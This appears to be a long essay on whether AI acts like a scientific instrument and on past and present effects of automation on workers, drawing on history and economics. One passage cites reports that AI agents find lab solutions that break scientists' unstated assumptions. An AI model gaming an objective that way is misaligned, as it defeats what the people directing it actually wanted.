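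The estimate depends on whether research speeds up in proportion to the thinking that goes into it. The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb found in 2020 that doubling the density of computer chips took about eighteen times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. AI would have to add enough research effort to more than offset this kind of decline in productivity per researcher. More thinking also can't shorten a trial that has to follow patients for five years. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* accepts this second point and expects mathematics and computer science to speed up much more than drug development.

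Hybrid corn also separated the companies that had the breeding method from the farmers who used its results. Seed saved from a hybrid crop yields less, so farmers had to buy new seed every year. They grew more corn without learning to breed hybrids, and they came to depend on the companies that bred them.

### Who got to look through the lens

Antonie van Leeuwenhoek, a cloth merchant in Delft, made tiny single-lens microscopes that were the best of his time. In the 1670s he became the first person known to have seen bacteria. He described what he saw in letters to the Royal Society in London, but he kept secret how he made his best lenses and how he used them to see the smallest creatures. He let visitors look only through lesser instruments.

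Leeuwenhoek's secrecy made his findings hard to check. The Royal Society had to ask Robert Hooke to repeat the observations, and he succeeded in 1677. By the 1690s Hooke was complaining that almost nobody but Leeuwenhoek still did serious work with the microscope. Yet Leeuwenhoek may have been hiding a known technique. In 2021 researchers scanned one of his strongest surviving microscopes with neutrons and concluded that he had probably made its lens by a method Hooke had published.

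Large modern telescopes are too expensive for individual astronomers to own, so committees allocate the observing time. In the application round that closed in October 2024, astronomers asked for about 78,000 hours on the James Webb Space Telescope, roughly nine times as many as were available. Panels of other astronomers rank the proposals by scientific merit without seeing the applicants' names. The observations usually become public within a year, so a student whose proposal failed can still make a discovery with somebody else's data. Meta's planned auction for extra computing would instead favour whoever could pay the most.

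Most people have never used either kind of instrument. They benefited from the microscope without owning one, through clean water, sterile surgery, vaccines and antibiotics, though economists still argue over how much each contributed. In 2005 David Cutler and Grant Miller credited clean water with nearly half of the fall in deaths in large American cities between 1900 and 1936, but a later reanalysis found a much smaller effect. About two centuries also passed between Leeuwenhoek's first sight of bacteria and the proof that particular bacteria cause particular diseases, so the people who benefited lived generations after him.

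DeepMind could have sold AlphaFold's predictions on request, as Clubic's *Le mea culpa du Prix Nobel de l'IA* points out, but it put the structures in a free database, which suits people who will never own the instrument. Kohli reports that more than three million scientists in 190 countries have used the database. Isomorphic Labs, which Hassabis founded, has since developed an updated version of AlphaFold 3 for its own drug research and has 17 candidate medicines in development, according to Hindustan Times' *AI companies want to become frontier scientific researchers*. A company needs to recover its costs, but patients will benefit only if the medicines work and somebody can pay for them.

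According to the same article, it is odd that AI companies sell their services to accountants without going into accountancy, but use their own tools to do science. Ordinary researchers can still build small AI systems. The Oxford physicist Héloïse Stevance, for example, trained a supernova detector on her laptop with 15,000 examples. But only a few very rich companies can build the most capable models, and those companies decide when anyone else may use them.

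### More papers on fewer subjects

Qianyue Hao, Fengli Xu, Yong Li and James Evans provide the broadest evidence on how AI has affected research so far in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (2026). They collected 41.3 million natural science papers dating back to 1980, trained a language model to identify those that had used AI, and checked its labels against experts' judgments.

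Hao and colleagues found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, received almost five times as many citations, and became leaders of research projects 1.37 years earlier. But AI research covered a range of topics about 4.6% narrower than other research. They measured this by placing papers in a mathematical space where papers on similar subjects lie close together, then comparing how widely batches of papers spread. AI research also led to 22% less engagement between scientists, measured by how much later papers citing the same work also cited one another.

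Hao and colleagues suggest that AI draws scientists towards questions for which plenty of data already exists. Instruments have often steered research in a similar way, since astronomers with a new telescope study what they can see with it. The narrowing is also small, though it could matter if the next big discovery lies in a neglected subject.

The gains for individuals may be smaller than they look. Hao and colleagues compared people who chose to use AI with people who didn't, and the first group may have been more ambitious or better funded to begin with. Citations also depend partly on competition for readers' attention, so if every scientist adopted AI, they couldn't all be cited five times as often as their colleagues.

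In most of these papers, scientists directed the work and used AI to classify images or find patterns in data, so the study supports comparing AI to an instrument mainly for older systems. It provides little evidence about systems that propose their own answers.

### A year in mathematics

In October 2025 a manager at OpenAI claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems from a well-known collection. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that GPT-5 had instead found published solutions that the keeper of the collection had missed. The episode embarrassed OpenAI but showed that GPT-5 was a good search tool, which fits the comparison of AI to a scientific instrument.

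Ten months later, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reported new results that an internal version of the company's Astra model had found. The tokens needed to find all the solutions would have cost roughly $2,000. People prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then translated its arguments into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

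On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from a newer, unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems and used one fixed procedure for most of the results. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that nearly all came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, a system that carries out many steps on its own. The average result used about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

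Many of these results still need checking. By late November, about 42% of the main ones had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Within a day of the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and corrected fourteen others, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems that the model failed to solve, which would help mathematicians judge how reliable the model is.

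Even with a Lean proof, people still have to check that the formal statement is the one the paper claims to prove, because the computer only confirms that the statement follows from its assumptions. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the mathematics of fluids that carries a $1 million prize. A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge later showed that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the accompanying paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean code probably does solve the problem, but by a different route from the paper's. OpenAI said its models might have come up with two distinct proofs.

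Understanding a proof is harder than checking it. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who found one of his favourite problems among those solved but couldn't follow the paper. He said that if he had received it as a journal editor, it would have gone "straight into the bin". The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM, 2026) called OpenAI's release "a demonstration of power" and urged mathematicians to stop working with the company. Others were delighted, and Infobae reports that Michael Douglas of Harvard saw the start of a new era for mathematics and mathematical physics.

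People apparently chose most of the 4,000 problems, but perhaps not all. Several mathematicians suspected that the model had posed some of the questions itself, because these were so specific or so contrary to what experts believed that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. OpenAI didn't answer when Scientific American asked about this.

OpenAI was less open with a later result. On 26 October it said its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics beneath modern physics, but it gave the 1,147-page proof only to a committee of five physicists. The committee wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before releasing it, which is a sensible precaution after the withdrawn manuscripts. But SMARTmania's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999* reported that a day earlier, an independent advisory group of mathematicians had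 warned companies against choosing in advance who sees results first, because this gives some researchers an unfair advantage. Leeuwenhoek was more open about his results, though he kept his methods secret.

AI can also help mathematicians without taking over. Days before the October release, Meta said that mathematicians had used its ordinary chat product to help write six papers that solve five open problems, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026). The product was already available to the public, and the mathematicians put their names to the results.

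### Arguments over credit

People credit Galileo, not his telescope, with discovering the moons of Jupiter, but arguments over who or what deserves credit for a discovery have become common with AI. Experts told Scientific American that two of the August results used existing ideas from the mathematical literature without properly citing them. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had been working on Navier–Stokes, alleged that OpenAI had gained access to their data and used their ideas, but OpenAI denied it.

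A similar dispute followed in biology. In September Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said that Claude had helped to discover a new enzyme system. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, presented the system as a potential successor to CRISPR, the gene-editing technique. But a research group in Copenhagen said it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, according to the New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

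The dispute matters for bargaining power as well as credit. Scientists type unpublished data and half-finished ideas into the systems of AI companies that may be doing research in the same field. A small laboratory that relies on such a system could become much more capable and still lose bargaining power, because its unpublished ideas were most of what it had to offer a larger partner.

### AI at the laboratory bench

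In the laboratory, AI has begun to replace the person who operates the instrument. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory connected a language model to an electron microscope, which otherwise requires weeks of training for advanced work. The News International's *AI electron microscope* reports that the assistant can only combine actions that the researchers have approved. When they asked for a series of images of a sample at different angles, it first changed the direction of the scan instead of tilting the sample, and they had to explain the difference.

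Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company in Boston, gave a model more freedom. Working with OpenAI, its scientists asked ChatGPT to devise recipes for producing a protein, and robots tested the recipes. The model ran more than 30,000 experiments in six months and cut the cost by 40%, according to Yellowstone Public Radio's *Scientists are teaching AI-powered robots to run lab experiments* (2026). Other scientists haven't yet reviewed the paper on this work. Ginkgo's founders say people still have to provide the right questions and constraints.

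Constraints are hard to write down in full. Kohli reports that AI agents tend to find solutions that break scientists' unstated assumptions. For example, someone who asks for the cheapest way to make a protein may get a method that no factory could use. Kohli expects scientists to become "architects of questions" as a result, but he also expects AI to suggest important questions before anyone thinks to ask them, which would put it in competition with scientists for that role.

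Two tests of AI as an independent researcher had different results. Sakana AI, a research company in Tokyo, submitted three papers by its "AI scientist" to a workshop attached to a large AI conference. It reported that one passed a first round of peer review, which almost a third of the human-written papers failed. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. A check on one of the papers with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had much the same outcome. Two cases are too few to estimate a failure rate. The original authors may also have favoured their own approach, but they knew the questions better than a conference reviewer would.

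The companies also measure how much of their own research AI does. OpenAI said in *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026, that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in over half of its successful tasks of four to eight hours. Anthropic said the same month that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, so the exact share may be wrong, but a change that large in six months is unlikely to be just measurement error.

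An intern works on questions that somebody else has set, but OpenAI's next target, an automated AI researcher by March 2028, sounds like a system that could take on whole projects. Amodei (2024) had already described such a system in *Machines of Loving Grace*. His "powerful AI" would take on tasks lasting weeks, order materials and direct experiments "in the way a smart employee would". He imagined millions of copies at work as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", a description few people would apply to instruments.

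### Where the comparison stops fitting

The comparison to an instrument no longer fits at the second step of research, proposing an answer. It still fits AlphaFold, because people framed the question and used AlphaFold to predict protein shapes, with a method they could test against measurements. OpenAI's mathematics model received a problem and returned a complete argument. To do the equivalent, Galileo's telescope would have had to report the discovery of four moons and explain how they moved.

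People still choose most of the questions and judge most of the results. Hassabis thinks AI is least likely to replace human scientists, for now, in choosing questions. "Asking the right question is the hardest part of science," he told Manyika. He proposed training an AI system only on what people knew in 1910 to see whether it comes up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. AI's mathematical results in 2026 don't meet that standard, since OpenAI's model mostly solved problems that people had already posed.

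But choosing good questions is cognitive work too, so a system that failed Hassabis's test wouldn't qualify as a superintelligence. If superintelligence arrives, people could still choose the questions because they wanted to, or because the law required it, but science would no longer depend on them to do it. Telescopes and microscopes always needed a person to use them, so we can't predict from their history how that would turn out.

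### If people only received the results

Zuckerberg promises that everyone will benefit from scientific advances and "be able to contribute to scientific progress". The first promise could come true without the second. Families benefited from clean water without helping to discover bacteria, and a drug developed by a superintelligence could cure a patient as well as one developed by a human chemist. So living standards could rise a great deal, as long as companies released the results and people could afford them. Whether scientists would still earn a living is part of a larger question about wages.

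The second promise is weaker than it looks. Zuckerberg's main example is that people's "direct involvement" will help develop personalised therapies and speed up trials. That may be valuable, especially for rare diseases that drug companies neglect, but a patient in a trial mostly contributes her body and her medical records. She gains a little say over research only if she can also direct an AI system to study her disease and get enough computing power for it to make progress.

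The campaign against polio is a better precedent than the microscope for people who direct research without doing it. From 1938, millions of Americans sent small donations, often a dime, to a foundation that fought the disease. The donors weren't scientists, but together they decided that polio mattered, and their money paid for Jonas Salk's vaccine. A patients' group with access to a superintelligence might do the same in far less time. This is probably the strongest form of Zuckerberg's case, since people would need only aims and resources, not scientific talent.

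The donors also needed somebody trustworthy to judge the result. The foundation asked Thomas Francis of the University of Michigan, rather than Salk, to evaluate the trial, which involved about 1.8 million children. In April 1955 he announced that the vaccine worked. Within weeks, doctors were reporting polio in children who had just received it, and health officials traced the cases to batches from one manufacturer that contained live virus. They could do this because they understood how the vaccine worked and what could go wrong in making it. Kohli warns that people who depend on systems they don't fully understand may accept the answers without enough scrutiny. If nobody could follow how a superintelligence had designed a vaccine, officials might still count the sick children, but they would need another AI system to learn why the vaccine had failed.

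## What happened to workers whose tasks machines took over?

Optimists about AI and work usually accept that machines will take some people's jobs, but expect new jobs to replace them. Zuckerberg promised an "abundance of jobs" in Meta's August essay. Fore (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says the future will have an 'abundance of jobs'*, lists some of the careers he has in mind, including designers of virtual worlds and "personal biologists" who work out treatments for individual patients. Han (2026), in *AI Civilization and the Transformation of Work*, argues that each earlier technological revolution displaced workers but created more work than it destroyed.

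New jobs can make up for lost ones in the national statistics without helping the workers who were displaced. If an accounting firm dismisses a bookkeeper of 50 and a software firm hires a graduate of 22, total employment doesn't change. So we need to ask separately about the displaced workers, the people who started work later and the workforce as a whole.

### Britain's long wait for higher pay

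Britain industrialised first, and its workers waited decades for much of the benefit. In *Engels' pause*, Allen (2009) finds that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while the average real wage, which is pay adjusted for the cost of living, rose by only 12%. Allen named this lag in wages after Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of England's industrial workers in 1845. Between 1840 and 1900 the real wage grew faster than output per worker, by 123% against 90%.

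If pay grew that much more slowly than output, somebody other than workers received most of the early gains. The labour share is the part of national income paid for work rather than to owners of capital and land. It rises and falls with the real wage divided by output per worker, so a labour share that started at 60% would have fallen to

60% × 1.12 / 1.46 = 46%

In Allen's series, labour's share of national income fell from about 60% in the late eighteenth century to around half by the middle of the nineteenth, while the share going to profits rose from 20% to over 40%.

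Allen explains the pause in wage growth by a shortage of capital. The new machines made factories and equipment much more profitable to own, especially as Britain had too few of them. The owners saved a good part of their profits and built more. By the middle of the century investment had caught up with what the technology required, and wages began to rise with output. Other historians blame events that had little to do with machines, such as bad harvests, the wars against Napoleon and the Corn Laws, which kept bread expensive until 1846. If they are right, the pause was partly bad luck, and a new technology needn't bring another one.

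Historians also disagree about how much wages rose. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, collects the competing estimates and lowers Allen's figure for output per worker from 46% to 39%:

| Estimate | Rise in real earnings, 1780–1840 |
|---|---|
| Charles Feinstein | 12% |
| Feinstein's pay data with Allen's price index | 18% |
| Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf | 35% |
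| Gregory Clark | 46.5% |

Feinstein estimates that pay grew less than a third as much as output, while Clark estimates that it grew more than output, with no pause. Allen considers Clark's wage series unconvincing, and Crafts sees no good reason to prefer either of the two higher estimates. But the estimates vary too widely to treat the 12% figure as settled.

Even with the lower wage figures, Crafts finds that the labour share hardly fell. He distinguishes what a wage buys the worker from what it costs the employer. Suppose a mill pays a spinner the same money wage for twenty years while the price of its cloth halves. The mill must sell twice as much cloth to pay her, but if bread costs what it used to, she is hardly better off. Something similar happened across Britain, because the price of exports such as cotton cloth fell quickly and the cost of living didn't. Crafts puts the labour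 share at 56% in 1800 and 60% in 1860. By his account, profits grew mainly at the expense of landowners' rents.

The rapid fall in export prices also gave customers abroad part of the gain from Britain's cotton machines. Crafts adds that the population was growing by 1.13% a year between 1770 and 1820, about three times as fast as before. In earlier centuries, growth like that would have cut real wages by about a quarter, so a small rise was arguably a good result.

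The dispute matters a great deal for judging whether capitalists took the workers' share, but less for judging how soon an ordinary worker would have noticed an improvement. By Allen's figures, real wages didn't grow between 1800 and 1830. A woman who entered a mill at 15 in 1800 and never lost a job to a machine would still have been 45 before average pay began to rise. On the more optimistic series, her pay would have risen noticeably during her working life.

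### The handloom weavers

Averages also hide what happened in particular trades. Handloom weavers, who wove cloth at home or in small workshops, are the best-known losers from industrialisation, although machines helped them at first. In the late eighteenth century new machines made yarn cheap and plentiful, but weaving still needed a person at every loom, so employers competed for weavers. Around 1800 a good cotton weaver could earn more than 20 shillings a week.

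Almost anyone could learn to weave plain cotton in a few weeks, so high pay drew in farm workers, Irish migrants and, after 1815, discharged soldiers. Earnings fell steeply in the first two decades of the nineteenth century, when Britain still had few power looms. The number of power looms then rose from about 14,000 in 1820 to about 100,000 in 1833 and 250,000 in 1850. By the early 1830s many handloom weavers were earning around 6 shillings a week. Food had become cheaper since 1800, but not nearly enough to make up for the fall in earnings.

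The weavers repeatedly asked Parliament for help. In 1808 it rejected a minimum wage for them, and until 1824 the law banned trade unions. When textile workers began to smash machines in 1811, Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death. In 1841 a royal commission advised the weavers to leave the trade and keep their children out of it.

Many handloom weavers' children found other work, often in the factories. Mill owners mostly hired women and teenagers to tend power looms, so a 50-year-old weaver might earn less than his daughter. The cotton industry had roughly 240,000 handloom weavers in the 1820s and perhaps 40,000 by 1850, after many had died or given up the trade. The weavers suffered even though the industry was growing and jobs were plentiful, and their successors did better than the weavers had in their last years at the loom.

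The weavers' history also shows the risk of judging a technology early. An observer in 1795 could have cited weavers' rising pay as evidence that machines made them more valuable, and this was true until machines could also weave.

### Telephone operators

It is hard to tell how much of the weavers' decline the power loom caused, because we can't observe what would have happened in Britain without it. The replacement of American telephone operators is closer to an experiment. For decades, young women had connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T, the dominant telephone company, replaced most local operators in over half of the country's network with dial telephones and mechanical switches.

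The company replaced operators one exchange at a time, and the timing depended partly on factors that had little to do with the local job market. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in December 1924, while Lowell, a similar town ten miles away, kept its operators until March 1939. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, used these differences in timing to estimate how the machines affected workers. They searched more than 26,000 newspaper pages to find when cities switched, and compared 261 smaller cities that had switched by 1940 with over 2,500 that had not.

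In 1920, about 4% of young, white, American-born women who had jobs were telephone operators. (AT&T didn't hire Black operators until after 1940.) Up to 40% of operators left each year, so perhaps one in seven of the women in this group born around 1900 worked as an operator at some time. After a city automated its telephone exchanges, the number of young operators there fell by 50% to 80%.

To find out what became of the women who already had these jobs, Feigenbaum and Gross followed them from one census to the next, ten years later. Most women changed their surnames when they married, so the researchers used family trees that genealogists had put online. They traced about 27,000 operators and compared them with working women of similar age and background from the same neighbourhoods.

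Older operators lost the most. Operators over 25 were about 7 percentage points less likely to be working at all a decade later if their city had switched to dial. Operators of any age who were still working were about 10 points more likely to have moved to a lower-paying occupation. In a government survey of 78 displaced operators, 18 were working for the telephone company again a year after losing their jobs, and 33 had found work in other industries, in places such as shops, offices and factories. Many had been unemployed for a time and then earned less than before.

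Younger women who came of age after the change did much better. Feigenbaum and Gross found no fall in the share who had jobs, because more became typists, secretaries and restaurant workers. Women aged 16 to 20 did slightly worse than they might have, because they were more likely to end up in restaurant work, which paid less. Feigenbaum and Gross found no general fall in wages either, but their data couldn't rule out a change of 10% in either direction.

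The employment estimate is also uncertain. The machines removed jobs equal to 0.66% of this group of young women, and are estimated to have raised the group's employment rate by 0.03 percentage points. But the margin of error doesn't quite rule out a fall as large as the original loss. The matching growth in typing and restaurant jobs makes it more believable that new entrants found other work.

Young women's employment fell after the changeover to machines in the places the Great Depression hit hardest. They may also have had more trouble finding other work in manufacturing cities, where most jobs were for men. A machine can therefore affect two similar workers quite differently if one of them needs a new job during a recession.

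Customers gained little. Telephone companies often raised their charges after installing the machines, and Feigenbaum and Gross estimate that dialling saved a typical business less than an hour and a half per telephone each year. Han lists operators among the workers whom automation displaced before new industries created more jobs. The evidence supports his optimism about the next generation better than optimism about the operators.

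### Where new jobs come from

Feigenbaum and Gross found that most of the growth in typing and secretarial work after the changeovers came from industries that had never employed such workers in that city. They give the example of a doctor who hires a stenographer to take notes on patients, a new job that used an old skill. They think some employers may have wanted typists all along but couldn't compete with the telephone company for young women.

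This fits a theory by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo that automation gives employers a reason to invent new tasks for the workers it frees. The same study found no similar spread of waitresses into new industries, so some of the displaced demand may have gone into more of the same work.

*New Frontiers* (2024), by David Autor, Caroline Chin, Anna Salomons and Bryan Seegmiller, provides the best-known measure of new work over a longer period. It used successive editions of the Census Bureau's index of job titles to find when each title first appeared. It estimated that about 60% of American workers in 2018 were in jobs whose titles had joined the index since 1940, such as wind turbine technician and cybersecurity analyst. A forecaster in 1940 who considered only which existing jobs machines might take would have missed most of the work that people did later.

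That is a good reason to distrust lists of doomed occupations, but the 60% figure has limits as a forecast. A new title doesn't always mean a new kind of work, since a medical stenographer did much the same work as other stenographers. Autor and his colleagues also found that inventions that automate an occupation's tasks slow the creation of new work in it. Since about 1980, new work has grown mostly in well-paid professions and, to a lesser degree, in low-paid services, with less in the middle. Someone who lost a factory job might qualify only for the low-paid new jobs.

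The pace of job loss also matters. If 60% of jobs had new titles after 78 years, and the change was steady, then new jobs replaced about 1.2% of the remaining old ones each year. Over ten years that comes to 11% of all jobs. If AI took over a fifth of existing jobs in a decade, new kinds of work would have to appear almost twice as fast as they have since 1940 to replace them all. Growth in existing jobs, such as nursing, could make up for some of the losses.

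### Bargaining over the gains

Even a worker who keeps her job may not share in the gains from the machine. In *Power and Progress* (2023), Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue that higher productivity has never led automatically to higher pay. They think pay rises only if the technology makes employers want more workers and the workers have enough power to claim part of the gain.

A supermarket with self-service tills can illustrate the first condition. After it dismisses half its cashiers, its average productivity (sales per employee) rises, but it has no reason to hire another cashier. A machine that lets nurses do some of a doctor's work may instead give a hospital a reason to hire more nurses, because each additional nurse is worth more to it. Acemoglu and Johnson say that companies and governments choose which of these kinds of technology to develop, and that today's technology industry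 leans too far towards replacing people.

On the second condition, they credit much of the shared prosperity of the late nineteenth century and the decades after 1945 to unions, wider voting rights and laws that limited employers' power. American dockworkers are an example of how organisation can help people whose jobs are at risk. In 1960 the West Coast union agreed to let shipping companies bring in labour-saving methods. In return, the companies paid into a fund that protected dockworkers' earnings and let older men retire early. The handloom weavers, whom the law kept from organising for much of their decline, got no comparable protection.

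Some of the history fits less well. Allen attributes the recovery in British wages to the growth of capital and gives unions no role, and fewer than one in ten British workers belonged to a union in the 1850s. In 2020, Crafts objected to an earlier use of the Engels' pause by Acemoglu and Restrepo. He argued that if the labour share didn't fall, economists need a different example of rapid automation that badly hurt workers as a group. In the 1920s, American factory workers' pay stayed far above its pre-war level while unions were losing members, and David and Wright attribute most of the increase to the fall in immigration.

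Acemoglu and Johnson could reply that Congress chose to restrict immigration, so politics still decided who gained. That seems fair, though it stretches their claim about workers' organisation. Workers in these cases gained bargaining power when employers were short of people, when workers could act together, or both. More productive machines did not by themselves create either condition. Acemoglu and Johnson's advice to develop technology that helps workers is also harder to follow than it sounds, because the same invention can help workers first and replace them later, as happened to the weavers.

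### The first years of AI

The distinction between helping and replacing workers has begun to appear in data on AI. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, studied payroll records through June 2026 for 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month. Their method, now common, is to rate each occupation by how much of its work AI could do or already does, then see whether employment has changed differently in the highly rated occupations. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* also describes this method.

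Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign of widespread job losses. Employment in their sample rose by about 6% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. It rose by about 4% even in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

Among people aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than it would have been if it had grown at the same rate as in the others. That shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers in the same occupations showed no comparable gap.

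The shortfall came mostly from employers hiring fewer young people. After 2022, young workers in exposed jobs became less likely to leave or lose those jobs, as did other workers. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite some early evidence from California of more layoffs among graduates in exposed jobs. Base pay had hardly changed in response, so the young people who were hired weren't obviously earning less.

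Young workers fared worst in occupations where people mainly use AI for automation, where it does the task for them. Employment was flat or rising in occupations where people mainly use AI for augmentation, to do the task better themselves. Brynjolfsson and colleagues took this distinction from Anthropic's data on how people use Claude. The finding supports Acemoglu and Johnson's view that the direction of technology matters, though the pattern for augmentation was less clear in more recent usage data.

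Critics have proposed several other explanations. According to Fortune (2026), economists at Google blamed interest rates, which rose sharply in 2022 and made companies more cautious. Another suspect is remote work. Many of the exposed jobs are ones that people can do from home, and an employer may hesitate to hire a beginner if nobody is in the office to train her. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested both ideas, as well as the possibility that something had changed for jobs that need a degree. They compared employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations:

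| Adjusted for | Gap in employment growth (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 |
| Remote work, on a measure by Lambert and Schindler | 15.2 |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 |
| All three | 8.0 |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap, and remote work explains only a little. Education explains about half, and once the researchers adjust for all three, the remaining gap is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. AI could still be a cause, because graduates' office work is the kind of work AI does best, and adjusting for education may remove part of AI's own effect. But if the job market for graduates were weak for some other reason, the result would be much the same.

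Other reasons for caution are that exposed and unexposed occupations were already moving apart at times before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic, and that the gap is larger in these payroll records than in national surveys. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and don't claim to have measured how much of the gap AI caused. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, reports that other researchers have found similar falls in the hiring of young workers in exposed jobs in the United States and Britain. AI seems a likely cause of at least part of the gap, but the evidence is much weaker than Feigenbaum and Gross's comparison of cities.

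When machines took over telephone switching, experienced operators lost their careers, while the next generation found other jobs. With AI, experienced workers have so far kept their jobs, while people starting their careers have found it harder to get hired, though AI may not be the cause. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI can replace knowledge from books and written procedures more easily than knowledge from practice. A junior lawyer who knows contract law would then be easier to replace than a partner who knows which clauses the other side will fight over. But the partner learned that as a junior, so firms that stop hiring beginners may run short of experienced people in twenty years.

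Some young people have found other work, as the would-be operators did. Growth in less exposed jobs made up for most of the loss, and total employment among 22- to 25-year-olds fell by only about 2%, while employment in every older group grew. Meta has put $115 million into a scheme that trains people as data-centre technicians in five weeks and guarantees graduates a job at one of its sites. That may help some young people, but a data centre needs far more technicians during construction than once it is running.

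Software provides early evidence of what AI adds for everyone else. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but the number of software releases by only 30%, according to a September 2026 article from MIT Sloan. Downloads didn't rise to match. A programmer can write code nearly three times as fast and still have to wait for others to decide what the product should do, test it and find customers. Those people may gain bargaining power while AI can't do their part. The programmers' prospects are less certain, since an employer that can't sell much more software may decide it needs fewer of them.

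None of this yet resembles the Engels' pause, in which output grows much faster than pay across the whole economy for decades. Less than four years of data can't confirm or rule out such a pause.

### Machines that could take the next job too

More years of the same data would settle some of these arguments, but the data would still be about AI systems that leave people with a great deal to do. The exposure ratings have the same limit, because researchers based the main ones on what language models could do when GPT-4 was new. A plumber counts as barely exposed because a chatbot can't mend a pipe, but a later system that can design and control a capable robot could still do her work.

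Brynjolfsson and colleagues decline to forecast from their figures. They observe that in earlier waves of technology "the generality of human capability led to continued employment and rising real wages". People who left the farms benefited from this generality, as did the generation after the telephone operators and handloom weavers, because people could still do work the machines couldn't, such as typing or tying a power loom's broken threads.

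Superintelligence would leave few such gaps in cognitive work. If a law firm thought of a new kind of job for the people it no longer needed, it could give that job to the machine on the same day. Physical work would last longer, and customers might still prefer a human nurse or teacher. But we can't use past rates of job creation to predict how many such jobs there would be or what they would pay, because in every past case employers had to hire a person for the new work.

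## What changes when machines can do the thinking as well?

Earlier machines took over some of a person's tasks and often made the remaining ones more valuable. A threshing machine beat out the grain, but the farmer still had to decide what to plant and when to sell, and those decisions mattered more when he had more grain. A superintelligence could make those decisions too, and do most of the new mental work that followed, so employers might need people for very little of it.

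Economists have studied this possibility mostly through models of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do every task people do. Some include physical tasks because they assume AI will control robots. A superintelligence might lack capable robots, but it would meet the definition for nearly all cognitive work. Economists can use these models to work out what would happen to pay if someone built such a system, but not to predict whether or when anyone will.

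### Three effects of automation

Acemoglu and Restrepo divide production into tasks, each done by a person or a machine. In their model, automation affects workers in three ways. Machines take over people's tasks, which reduces the demand for labour (the displacement effect). Production becomes cheaper, so firms and customers can afford more of everything, including the work that people still do (the productivity effect). New tasks also appear in which people are better than machines (the reinstatement effect).

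Suppose a product takes one hour of task A and one hour of task B, so a worker makes four units in an eight-hour day. If each unit sells for $20 and we ignore other costs, an hour of her work brings in $10. If a machine then takes over task A at negligible cost, she can spend the whole day on task B and make eight units. At the same price, an hour of her work now brings in $20, and her pay can double if firms compete for workers.

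That is the productivity effect. But if customers want no more units than before, the firm needs only half its workers, and the displacement effect is larger. Some of the displaced workers may find work doing a new task, C, such as adapting the product to each customer.

Capital's share of income stayed fairly stable for most of the twentieth century. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, gives one possible reason, which is that people invented new tasks about as fast as machines took over old ones.

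### A ceiling on the wage

Now suppose that a machine learns to do task B as well. No employer has a reason to pay a person more for an hour of task B than the machine costs for the same work. The wage therefore can't exceed

w = q × r

where q is the amount of compute needed to replace an hour of a person's work and r is the price of a unit of compute. If q is 0.01 and r is $500, the ceiling is $5 an hour.

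Moving to a new task doesn't help workers if machines can do that task too. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Korinek and Suh argue that most new jobs are new combinations of very small, old tasks. A "prompt engineer", who writes instructions for AI systems, has to decide what she wants, write it down, read the result and judge whether to try again. People could do all of that long before the job existed. A machine that can do each of the small tasks can therefore do the new job too.

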